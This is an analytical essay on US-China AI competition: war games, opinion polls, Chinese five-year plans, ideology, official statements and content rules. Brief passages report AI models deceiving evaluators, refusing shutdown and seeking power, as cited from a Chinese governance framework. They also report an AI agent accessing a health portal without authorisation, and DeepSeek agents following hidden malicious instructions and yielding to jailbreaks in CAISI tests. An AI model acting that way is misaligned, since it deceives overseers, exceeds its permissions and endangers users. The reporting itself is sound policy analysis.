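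Organisers have less control over players' choices, but those choices can be biased in other ways. Nobody dies if a game ends in war, and players who want an interesting game may take risks that a president would not. On the other hand, people who volunteer for games about AI catastrophe may be unusually keen to prevent one. At least in the published accounts, the players who represent China are often Westerners, who bring their own picture of Chinese policy. These biases could make rival projects look more or less hostile than they would be, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

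War games also involve too few groups to estimate rates precisely. If none of six groups had recommended an attack, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as 39%, by the usual 95% standard. Many more runs would narrow this range, but only for people playing that scenario. At RAND, Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues hold off judging which policies are best until they have run a scenario enough times to identify trends.

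### What the two publics want

Surveys reach many more people than games do, but most are about AI in general. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents came from an online panel that was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question also doesn't measure hostility towards foreign developers, since a person who likes chatbots might be happy to use an American one.

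In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 American adults more directly about the speed of AI development. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Keeping the rules was preferred by 80%, and faster development by 9%. Yet about four in five respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

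Those answers are compatible if people think that the United States can stay ahead while being careful. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stricter regulation, came closer to asking what they would choose if being careful meant giving up the lead, in a poll with YouGov in mid-2024. Half of the voters said that the United States should use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

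People often cite the poll as evidence that Americans don't want a race, and it probably is. But in the more popular option, the United States still uses its lead to stop other countries, so support for caution doesn't imply support for leaving a rival alone.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. Some respondents might answer differently if told that China would continue alone. Asking some respondents about a verified agreement with China and others about an American pause that China had not joined would better test attitudes to joint limits.

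American views of China have also softened. In a Pew Research Center survey in the spring of 2025, 33% of Americans called China an enemy of the United States, down from 42% a year earlier, while 56% called it a competitor. This is limited encouragement for Chinese developers, because a modest change in public opinion is a poor guide to what a government will do. American controls on chip sales to China remained in force during that year.

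There is much less evidence about Chinese attitudes to a race. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models, the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing ran a quick survey of 566 people in China. More than 90% supported an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models, but far fewer supported the pause. The survey is old, and its sample was not representative. It also did not ask about attacking American companies, and answers to such a question would be hard to interpret because respondents in China may be reluctant to contradict official policy.

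### Researchers and officials

The largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in 2023, did not cover whether one country's AI project would act against another's. Researchers could say more than the public about what a rival might gain by stealing or disabling a model, but the questions were mainly about the pace of progress and the risks of the technology. About 70% of the 2,778 respondents, who had published at leading conferences, thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority than it does.

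No published survey appears to have asked Chinese or American officials whether they would steal from, sabotage or attack a foreign AI developer. Qian's conversations in Washington about how large a lead is enough offer limited evidence instead. They were inconclusive, which suggests that many people there have no settled view on when a rival would become intolerable.

Officials planning a covert operation would have good reason to hide it in a survey. Researchers could partly get around this by describing an imaginary crisis and varying the details. Some officials might read that a rival is three months from superintelligence, and others that it is three years away. The versions could also differ in whether investigators would probably trace an act of sabotage. Comparing the answers would show which facts make hostility more attractive, even if few officials admitted to favouring it.

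## What rival states are building, and whether it amounts to a race for AGI

In the scenario for RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, China's leaders were spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. China's published plans, by contrast, mostly concern getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and mention AGI only briefly. Analysts disagree about how much that mention matters. The answer affects what Western developers should expect, because a government that thinks it is racing for superintelligence has far more reason to sabotage the leader than one that mainly wants more productive factories.

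### What the official plans contain

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out the AI Plus initiative in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are for AI devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Their "penetration rate" should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

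It is unclear what would count as reaching the 70% target. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported in December that AI had already passed 80% penetration in key industries, citing the state planning commission. A factory with a single AI camera might count towards that figure. The figure also covers industries rather than the devices and agents in the target, so it doesn't show that China is ahead of schedule.

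The numbers may matter more as signals. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes such plans as a call and response: leaders declare a technology a priority, and local officials, companies and universities compete to show that they are acting on it. In July 2026, for example, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* adopted the national 90% target for the city. Sheehan also notes that AI Plus does not present AGI as the source of the economic change Beijing wants, and that frontier research gets relatively little attention.

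The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is more ambitious. Martin Chorzempa, one of the experts in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Chapter 12 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) includes the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The clause ends a sentence encouraging work on agents, robots and several other kinds of AI. The English translation in Euclera's *15th five year plan 2026 2030* has "actively exploring", but "actively" is not in the Chinese text.

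The Chinese term is also ambiguous, since it can mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many tasks. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, used the term in 2023, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained it as general-purpose AI, according to ChinaTalk. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the national AI plan of 2017 included a phrase about "general artificial intelligence" models, so whether the mention is new depends partly on the translation.

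Other parts of the plan show Beijing's priorities more clearly. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields where China depends on foreigners. AI models are listed separately in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. This suggests that planners worry more about hardware than about being first to AGI, although a Chinese AGI project would also need better chips more than anything else. The government will also study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would be useful for training frontier models.

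### Who builds the models and who pays

Private companies build most of China's leading models. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large firms with many other businesses, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are much younger and concentrate on AI. DeepSeek gets its money from its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer. Zhipu has taken money from several state-led funds.

The state also runs its own laboratories. The one with the most obvious interest in AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 with backing from the city of Beijing and the science ministry. Its director is Song-Chun Zhu, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023, BIGAI and Peking University created a national key laboratory for general AI, according to BIGAI's brochure. In 2024, BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that it calls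 the world's first general intelligent agent. Tong Tong has had far less influence on the field than DeepSeek, so BIGAI may be less important than DeepSeek to China's progress towards AGI.

Local governments provide much of the practical help. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes a technology park outside Beijing where the city gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Such support varies from place to place, because many local governments have lost their income from selling land.

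According to the same report, state-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, but it leaves out other support, such as bank loans and cheap electricity. Private funding for AI in the United States was $285 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese government and state banks also promised hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025, including 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years from the Bank of China. This money is for the whole AI industry, including robots, new materials and biomanufacturing, and state banks tend to avoid risky research.

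China's private investors have not made up the difference. Sheehan cites data showing that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. In early 2025, Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). That averages about $160 billion each, nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

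### Who controls the computing power

Companies operate many of the computers, but the government increasingly decides where they go and which chips they contain. It aims to build a national network that would send work to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees this as a way to get more out of scarce chips. China's computing is fragmented, partly because state bodies have preferred to run their own small data centres. In November 2026, three government agencies published a plan to improve connections within and between computing centres, according to ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026).

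The Party has other ways to influence companies. A chatbot needs official approval before the public can use it, and Baidu waited months for permission to release its ERNIE bot in 2023. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when government buyers compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because large public contracts effectively require it.

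Charles Sun, who gives these examples of procurement and subsidies in the forum, concludes that the state shapes firms' incentives but does not order them to build particular models. Companies also remember the regulatory crackdown that began in 2020, in which Alibaba was a main target. Chinese law also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. So the government could probably commandeer a company's models or staff, but that does not mean it already runs the company as a state project.

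### How far behind China is

In January 2026, the American research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Qian found more recently that Chinese models are consistently months behind, which suggests that the gap has not closed.

The gap may be smaller on some tasks. According to Brookings, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 at complex reasoning, despite probably having much less computing power behind it. Distillation from American models may explain part of this, but Chinese laboratories have also published innovations of their own. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they provide little evidence about what companies on either side keep private.

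A country that can stay a few months behind the leader at a fraction of the cost has less need for a crash programme, as long as it can tolerate being second.

### Two readings of the same record

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the Party treats AGI as a top-priority project. His evidence includes the 2017 plan, BIGAI, and local AGI programmes in places such as Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai. He thinks contrasting AGI with practical applications is a mistake, because Beijing is pursuing both. Applications bring growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research could give China a form of AGI that doesn't depend on foreigners.

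Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke (The Wire China, 2025) argue that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that current methods will get there soon, and there was no sign of large spending on a project like the Manhattan Project. Rinehart, in *China's AI Strategy* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), also thinks Beijing cares more about adoption.

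The two sides sometimes rely on the same events, such as the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. Rinehart points out that the official summary called for an "application-oriented" approach. Johnson sees a tacit endorsement of AGI in the session because Xi Jinping also asked for advances in basic theory and for China to gain the advantage. Rinehart's reading is closer to the text, since Johnson infers a goal that the leadership did not name.

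Johnson also reads too much into AI Plus. He takes its targets for AI agents as evidence that "applied AGI" has become a national benchmark, but an agent that books train tickets would count towards those targets. His evidence about local programmes is stronger, though some of those programmes are tiny by the standards of frontier AI. ChinaTalk found that when the industry ministry made AGI a funding priority, the projects involved data centres with only 1,024 chips. The ministry grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse.

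Some of the sceptics' evidence is also dated. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. AGI has since at least entered the five-year plan, though Johanna Costigan, writing in the forum, notes that it was absent from the government's work report for 2026. She takes this to mean that AGI is a long-term interest but not urgent enough for the annual agenda.

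Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. China is plainly pursuing AGI if the term includes any capable general-purpose model, but there is little public evidence that Beijing is trying to build AGI in the sense of a system that would overpower every rival.

Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive wants to go on to superintelligence. In June 2026, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event that China should establish a long-term AGI organisation, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push*. Senior Beijing officials took part in the event, so they were evidently comfortable with the subject. But Yao called it a personal goal, which suggests that China did not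 already have a national project of this kind.

Brookings offers a third view, in which Chinese developers are running several races at once. They compete to make models efficient, to win users around the world and to put AI into cars, phones and robots. This view fits the companies' behaviour well, but how much of that behaviour is by choice is less clear. American export controls make it hard for Chinese firms to compete on computing power, and they might build American-style clusters if they could.

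Beijing's chip policy is perhaps the best public evidence against a sprint to AGI. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably have let its companies buy as many as they could. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati describes the policy as a careful mix, with foreign chips for the most advanced work and domestic chips for the rest. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress for now in order to become more independent. The policy is still consistent with a slower effort to build AGI entirely on Chinese technology.

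### What would settle the question

ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors to centralise resources radically while changing how they talk about AGI. Concentrated computing power would be the clearest sign. Sending jobs to underused data centres is not enough, since training a frontier model usually requires many chips working closely together. In early 2025 American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips, but no Chinese organisation was known to be doing so. Estimates of the number of AI chips that China added in 2024 start at about a million, and a tenth of those would fill such a cluster, so a shortage of chips doesn't rule out a secret project.

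Secrecy can be a clue to what a state is building. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Chinese laboratories still publish technical reports and release many of their best models for anyone to download. If several of them stopped at about the same time, that could be a similar clue. One company keeping a model private would be much weaker evidence, because the company might just want to charge for it.

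A crash programme would probably also move leading researchers from competing companies into one organisation. The government could build on its special system for deploying talent to major national tasks, which is due for improvement under the five-year plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests concern about losing secrets or people. But Chinese companies still compete for staff. For example, ByteDance hired a research vice president from Google DeepMind, and Tencent hired Yao.

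Finally, an AGI project would need someone in charge. China's vice-premier Ding Xuexiang leads a Party commission on science and technology that could in principle direct one. For now, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and the five-year plan gives companies that lead state research projects more freedom to choose their methods and partners. This arrangement is much less centralized than the Manhattan Project, which was run by generals and scientists.

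Any one of these signs could have an ordinary explanation, but all four together would be hard to explain without a crash programme. Their absence is weaker evidence that no such programme exists, because a government might hide them. Sheehan accepts that AI Plus could be a smokescreen for an AGI project, but thinks it more likely that the plan reflects the Party's real priorities, since it directs scarce money, chips and talent towards applications. That is a good argument against a very large secret project, but a weaker one against a small project that could grow quickly.

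### Russia

Russia's ambitions are much smaller. Its AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin updated in February 2024, sets a target of at least 1 exaflop of AI computing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. That is equivalent to between about 1,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on how precise the calculations have to be. American companies have built clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

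Russia's main AI developers are the technology company Yandex and the majority state-owned bank Sberbank. At the start of 2025, Putin told his government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI. Russia could therefore benefit from Chinese progress without leading a race itself. Russian hacking is a more immediate concern for Western developers than Russian AI models are.

### American moves towards a national project

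In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme but gave few details. It wanted Congress to provide long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI the highest priority for scarce supplies. Private companies would still have done much of the work, so the plan was closer to an arms-buying programme than to the secret government laboratories of the 1940s.

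Congress has not set up such a programme. In a defence law passed in December 2025, it asked only for a Pentagon committee to consider AGI and other advanced AI. Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. But it is a research programme with priorities such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, according to Business Standard. It has more in common with the scientific part of AI Plus than with a race for AGI.

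Like China, the United States has no single command over AI development and has not drafted staff for it. But it has far larger concentrations of chips, and some of its companies openly say they are trying to build AGI or something more powerful. Its government buys from those companies and wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that these companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify racing each other. A Chinese analyst who applied Johnson's standard of evidence would find it easier to conclude that the United States was racing than that China was. The analyst could cite the commission's recommendation, even though Congress did not act on it.

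### What the programmes reveal about hostility

A programme to spread AI through the economy gives Beijing several reasons to compete with Western developers. Chinese companies that give their models away can win customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups already build on these models. Such competition isn't hostile in itself. China's preferences for domestic suppliers come closer to excluding Western companies, though they currently affect Nvidia more than model developers.

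Such a programme gives much less reason for sabotage. Rinehart reports that an audience member at a Washington event in 2025 asked why the American lead had not been more destabilising. The audience member said that if he were Xi and heard what American laboratories were saying about AI, he would find that lead nearly intolerable. The panel largely left the question unanswered. One plausible answer is that China's leaders don't believe the laboratories. Rendall and colleagues expect such disbelief to reduce the risk of an attack for now.

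AI Plus could also make China more cautious, because if most of its factories and public services came to rely on AI, it would have more to lose from an exchange of attacks on data centres. Mei Danowski, also writing in the forum, notes that backup and disaster recovery systems appear in the cybersecurity section of a five-year plan for the first time. She thinks this probably reflects the growing tension with Western countries. Such preparations would be as useful against retaliation as against an unprovoked attack.

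Public plans are least informative about military work. The technology park outside Beijing has a showroom that displays chips for nuclear missiles near brain implants for paralysed patients, so civilian and military projects can be close together. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military for 2023 and 2024, but these include only the contracts the military chose to publish. A classified project could be training models on the same chips, with some of the same people, without appearing in either the five-year plan or the contract notices.

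The plans are even less informative about China's intelligence services, because the same government can have a ministry that wants AI in every factory and a spy agency that wants access to Anthropic's network.

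## What ideology and official statements reveal

China's Ministry of State Security had warned about foreign AI before, but its minister, Chen Yixin, went further in a September 2026 article for the official magazine China Cyberspace. He listed six dangers, with threats to Communist Party rule first. Western executives and officials also often describe the rivalry as a contest between forms of government. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether governments choose their enemies by ideology.

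### Ideology or power

Mark Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) that leaders feel more threatened by another state the further its governing beliefs are from their own. They worry that its success will inspire their opponents at home. They also assume that an ideological enemy will eventually turn on them, and are more likely to misread its signals.

Realists think power matters more than ideology. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argues that states respond mainly to how strong another state is, how close it is, how easily it could attack and how aggressive it seems. He found that shared ideology was a weaker reason for alliances and can even divide states if it requires them to accept a single leader.

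Communism did require that, and the split between China and the Soviet Union is a good test of both theories. Soviet power and the long border can't explain the split, since both were already there when the two countries became allies in 1950. But doctrine changed in 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin and called for peaceful coexistence with the West, which Mao came to regard as a betrayal of the revolution. In 1959 Moscow broke its promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its technical experts. This sequence supports Haas, who uses the case himself.

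What happened next supports the realists. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, Mao invited Richard Nixon to Beijing. China was still in the Cultural Revolution, and its ideology was deeply opposed to America's. But the Soviet Union had massed troops along the border, so Mao turned to the more distant power.

American AI partnerships in the Persian Gulf also fit the realist view better. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its planned users. That November, it authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both monarchies that allow little political opposition. American officials had worried about G42 mainly because of its links to China, and it agreed to remove Chinese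 equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

Haas could reply that his theory is about leaders' beliefs, and that Trump cares less about spreading democracy than most of his predecessors. That may be true, but this reply makes the theory harder to test. The Gulf states are also longtime security partners and too small to threaten the United States, so the case mostly shows that autocracy alone doesn't make Washington hostile.

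A better test for AI would compare how China treats Mistral, a French company, with how it treats OpenAI. If ideology matters most, Chinese intelligence should see the two companies as similar threats, since France and the United States are both democracies. If power matters most, it should see Mistral as much less of a threat, since France is less powerful. The realists' point about distance may be less useful here, because a hacker in Shanghai can reach a server in California as easily as a server in Taiwan.

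### What Chinese leaders say

In a July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", then immediately called on them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The second remark is evidently about American chip controls, but he accused no country by name and mentioned no company in his four main points. He also did not blame foreigners for the danger of losing control of AI. He did warn that AI should not erode the uniqueness of national cultures, which leaves room to treat a foreign chatbot as a political problem.

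Chen was more specific. The table summarises the six dangers in his article and whom he holds responsible.

| Danger | Who is responsible | Companies or products named |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, false rumours and fake accounts that undermine Party rule | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | None |
| Automated hacking of critical infrastructure | Some countries and organisations | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, by unnamed "US technology companies" |
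| Spying and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, and careless Chinese users of foreign AI | An open-source agent nicknamed "Lobster" |
| Technology controls, monopolised standards and closed-source systems | Unnamed countries with a lead in AI | None |
| Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and outdated laws | Nobody abroad | None |
| AI in warfare | Nobody directly, though his example is the American and Israeli conflict with Iran | None |

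The first danger matches Haas's theory, since Chen fears that outsiders will turn Chinese people against their government. The dangers from hacking, spying, technology controls and warfare depend more on rivals' capabilities than on their ideology, and a democratic China would probably worry about most of them too. Ideology therefore seems to account for only some of Beijing's fears.

Chen named the American models because of their hacking abilities, and did not accuse their developers of planning to use them against China. His complaint about closed-source systems comes closer to criticising the companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models private. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* describes the passage as criticising the United States without naming it. The remedies it lists from Chen include stronger Party leadership, better monitoring, more research on chips and deeper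 international cooperation. None involves action against a foreign developer, though a spy chief would be unlikely to announce such a plan in a magazine.

AI escaping human control is not among Chen's six dangers, but it appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee updates every year. The 2025 version warned that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself, seek power and "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). That passage attributes the danger to the technology, not to any country or company. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also finds growing concern about misuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's usual concern with controlling information. Both concerns apply to Chinese developers, who release many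 of the leading open models.

The 2026 version appeared on 14 September, the day after Chen's article. The cyberspace regulator guided its drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the new version discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. It also covers "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate what a population believes) and threats to ideological security. One clause lists supply cut-offs caused by "some countries'" export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI.

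OhmyNews considers this the most notable clause in the document. But the first version, from 2024, already contained a very similar complaint about export restrictions, so the clause is not a sign that Beijing's position has hardened. The framework is not a law, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as more of a governance "toolbox", so the framework is better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about than of what the government will do.

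Other official Chinese writing about American companies is much calmer. Xinhua's *前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026), a review of September's AI news, describes new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several security incidents, including an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health insurance portal. Xinhua simply reports that incident and adds what the companies have done to improve security, although it could easily have used the incident to portray OpenAI as an arm of American power.

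### What American leaders and companies say

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known ideological arguments for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that a dictator who had it could hold power more completely than any ruler in history. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep a comfortable lead, partly so they could slow down for safety without falling behind.

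Aschenbrenner also thought that China might make a last attempt to sabotage Western projects if it realised it was losing. His solution was to wait until an American victory was clear, then offer Beijing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise of noninterference in exchange for accepting limits on the technology. This plan faces the commitment problem, and his own argument gives Chinese leaders a reason to act before an American victory is clear.

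Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would then have a military advantage and could offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. The aim was to eventually convince even its worst adversaries that they were better off giving up the competition.

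Amodei's later writing is more explicit about China but distinguishes its government from its engineers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he said he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but that they were beholden to an authoritarian government. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he put the Chinese Communist Party first on a list of those who might use AI to seize or entrench power. The list also included democratic governments and AI companies. By September 2026, he was writing that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" for the world, according to Mint.

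Amodei's argument relies on China's ability as well as its form of government, since a weak autocracy couldn't take the lead. His company has made exceptions for other autocracies. In July 2025, Wired published a memo in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he was unhappy about enriching dictators. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that export controls hold back. These interests give officials in Beijing an easy reason to dismiss his fears, though they don't make those fears insincere.

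Trump talks about winning without much reference to ideology. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise to keep leading "China, and all others". He names China but no Chinese company, and "all others" presumably includes American allies. Rendall and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Neither man appeals to communism in these statements, which fit the view that competition causes hostility better than the view that regimes do.

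### How each side can use the other's words

Amodei's strategy of blocking access to chips is very close to the fourth danger on Chen's list. A Chinese official who wanted to prove that American companies support containing China could quote him, and an American official could use Chen's article in the same way. In the English translation by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to make full use of its system for mobilising national resources. Somebody who already expects a Chinese Manhattan Project would read this as an announcement of one. But Chen also asks for an "application-oriented" approach, and the five-year plan is much less dramatic.

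Press reports can make such statements sound more hostile. The Journal's article has Chen calling AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The Chinese text calls it the main battleground of "global" technological competition, and its phrase about strategic rivalry refers to major powers in general. That change is small, since the United States is plainly the main country Chen has in mind. Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte que la IA* goes further, turning a warning about what software can do into an accusation against the companies that make it. It reports that Chen singled out American technology companies as threats to the Party's position, but he had mentioned their models only in connection with hacking.

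In 1956, Khrushchev told Western diplomats, "We will bury you." Many Americans took this as a threat of nuclear war. Khrushchev later explained that he had meant capitalism would die out and the workers would bury it, which was ordinary Marxist doctrine. Haas's theory would predict this sort of misunderstanding between governments with very different beliefs.

Amodei had little control over how others interpreted his call for slower AI development, and Chinese officials and the American president each saw a slowdown as helping the other country. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called American proposals to slow down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hobble a rival, according to Mint. On the same day, Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that made only China happy.

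Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, relaying the New York Times, quotes the law professor Henry Gao, who thinks Chen's article shows that Beijing approaches safety talks as an adversary and won't trade political security for an agreement. His claim about political security is convincing, since the Party has never offered to bargain over its own rule. His claim that Beijing approaches the talks as an adversary is less certain, because on 15 September the foreign ministry called for international cooperation to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

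### How much weight public statements can bear

A statement is good evidence of hostility only if a hostile government would be much more likely to make it than a merely worried one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is willing to sabotage an American developer. If a willing government would publish something like Chen's article 90% of the time, and an unwilling one 75% of the time, reading it should raise the analyst's estimate to

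0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.75) ≈ 34%.

The numbers are invented, but the small change is realistic. Any security minister might warn about foreign spies and cyberattacks, since his job is to protect the country from them. Xi's support for human control is likewise only slightly reassuring, because almost every government says it wants to control AI, including any that intends to use it against others.

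Chen was writing partly for Chinese officials, who look to articles like his for instructions. His article is therefore a better guide to what those officials will watch for at home than to what his agents will do abroad. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he didn't mention Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls to slow down. Nothing indicates that he timed the article to answer them, so his silence is hard to interpret.

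Actions that follow a statement are more informative than the statement itself. Mint reports that Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August 2026, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said it had done so. Matching Mythos would be hostile only if the company had relied on stolen weights or unauthorised copying. This is one case, and a covert response might never become public, but it shows that a government can see a foreign model as a serious threat and respond by trying to build its own.

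### Whether ideology enters the models

Chinese law requires public AI services to follow the Party's political line. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values". The rules prohibit content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system, harms the country's image or encourages separatism. They also prohibit content that most countries would restrict, such as terrorist propaganda. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't cover models that companies use only internally or for research.

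A 2024 technical standard sets out how providers should test for compliance. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. They also need 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. To prevent models from avoiding politics altogether, the standard requires another 500 questions that they should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. These cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a compliant model has to discuss them in an approved way.

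China's government has since added rules on AI agents, companion chatbots and labels for AI-generated content, and regulators now put more effort into enforcement, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Together with foreign companies' own bans on Chinese users, the content rules help keep Western chatbots out of China. This exclusion is the clearest way ideology leads to hostile treatment of Western developers, though it is also the mildest form of hostility.

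The United States government has tested whether these rules affect DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own computers, so any bias it found was in the models themselves and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website. It reported these results:

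- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.
- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.
- That model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting around its safeguards. The American models complied with 8%.

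The figure for Party narratives depends on who decides what is misleading, and four times a low rate could still be low. CAISI also had an interest in the result. It is part of the Department of Commerce, which administers chip export controls and promotes American AI abroad. Trump's AI Action Plan also required it to look for Party propaganda in Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" when he announced the evaluation. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers can check the results.

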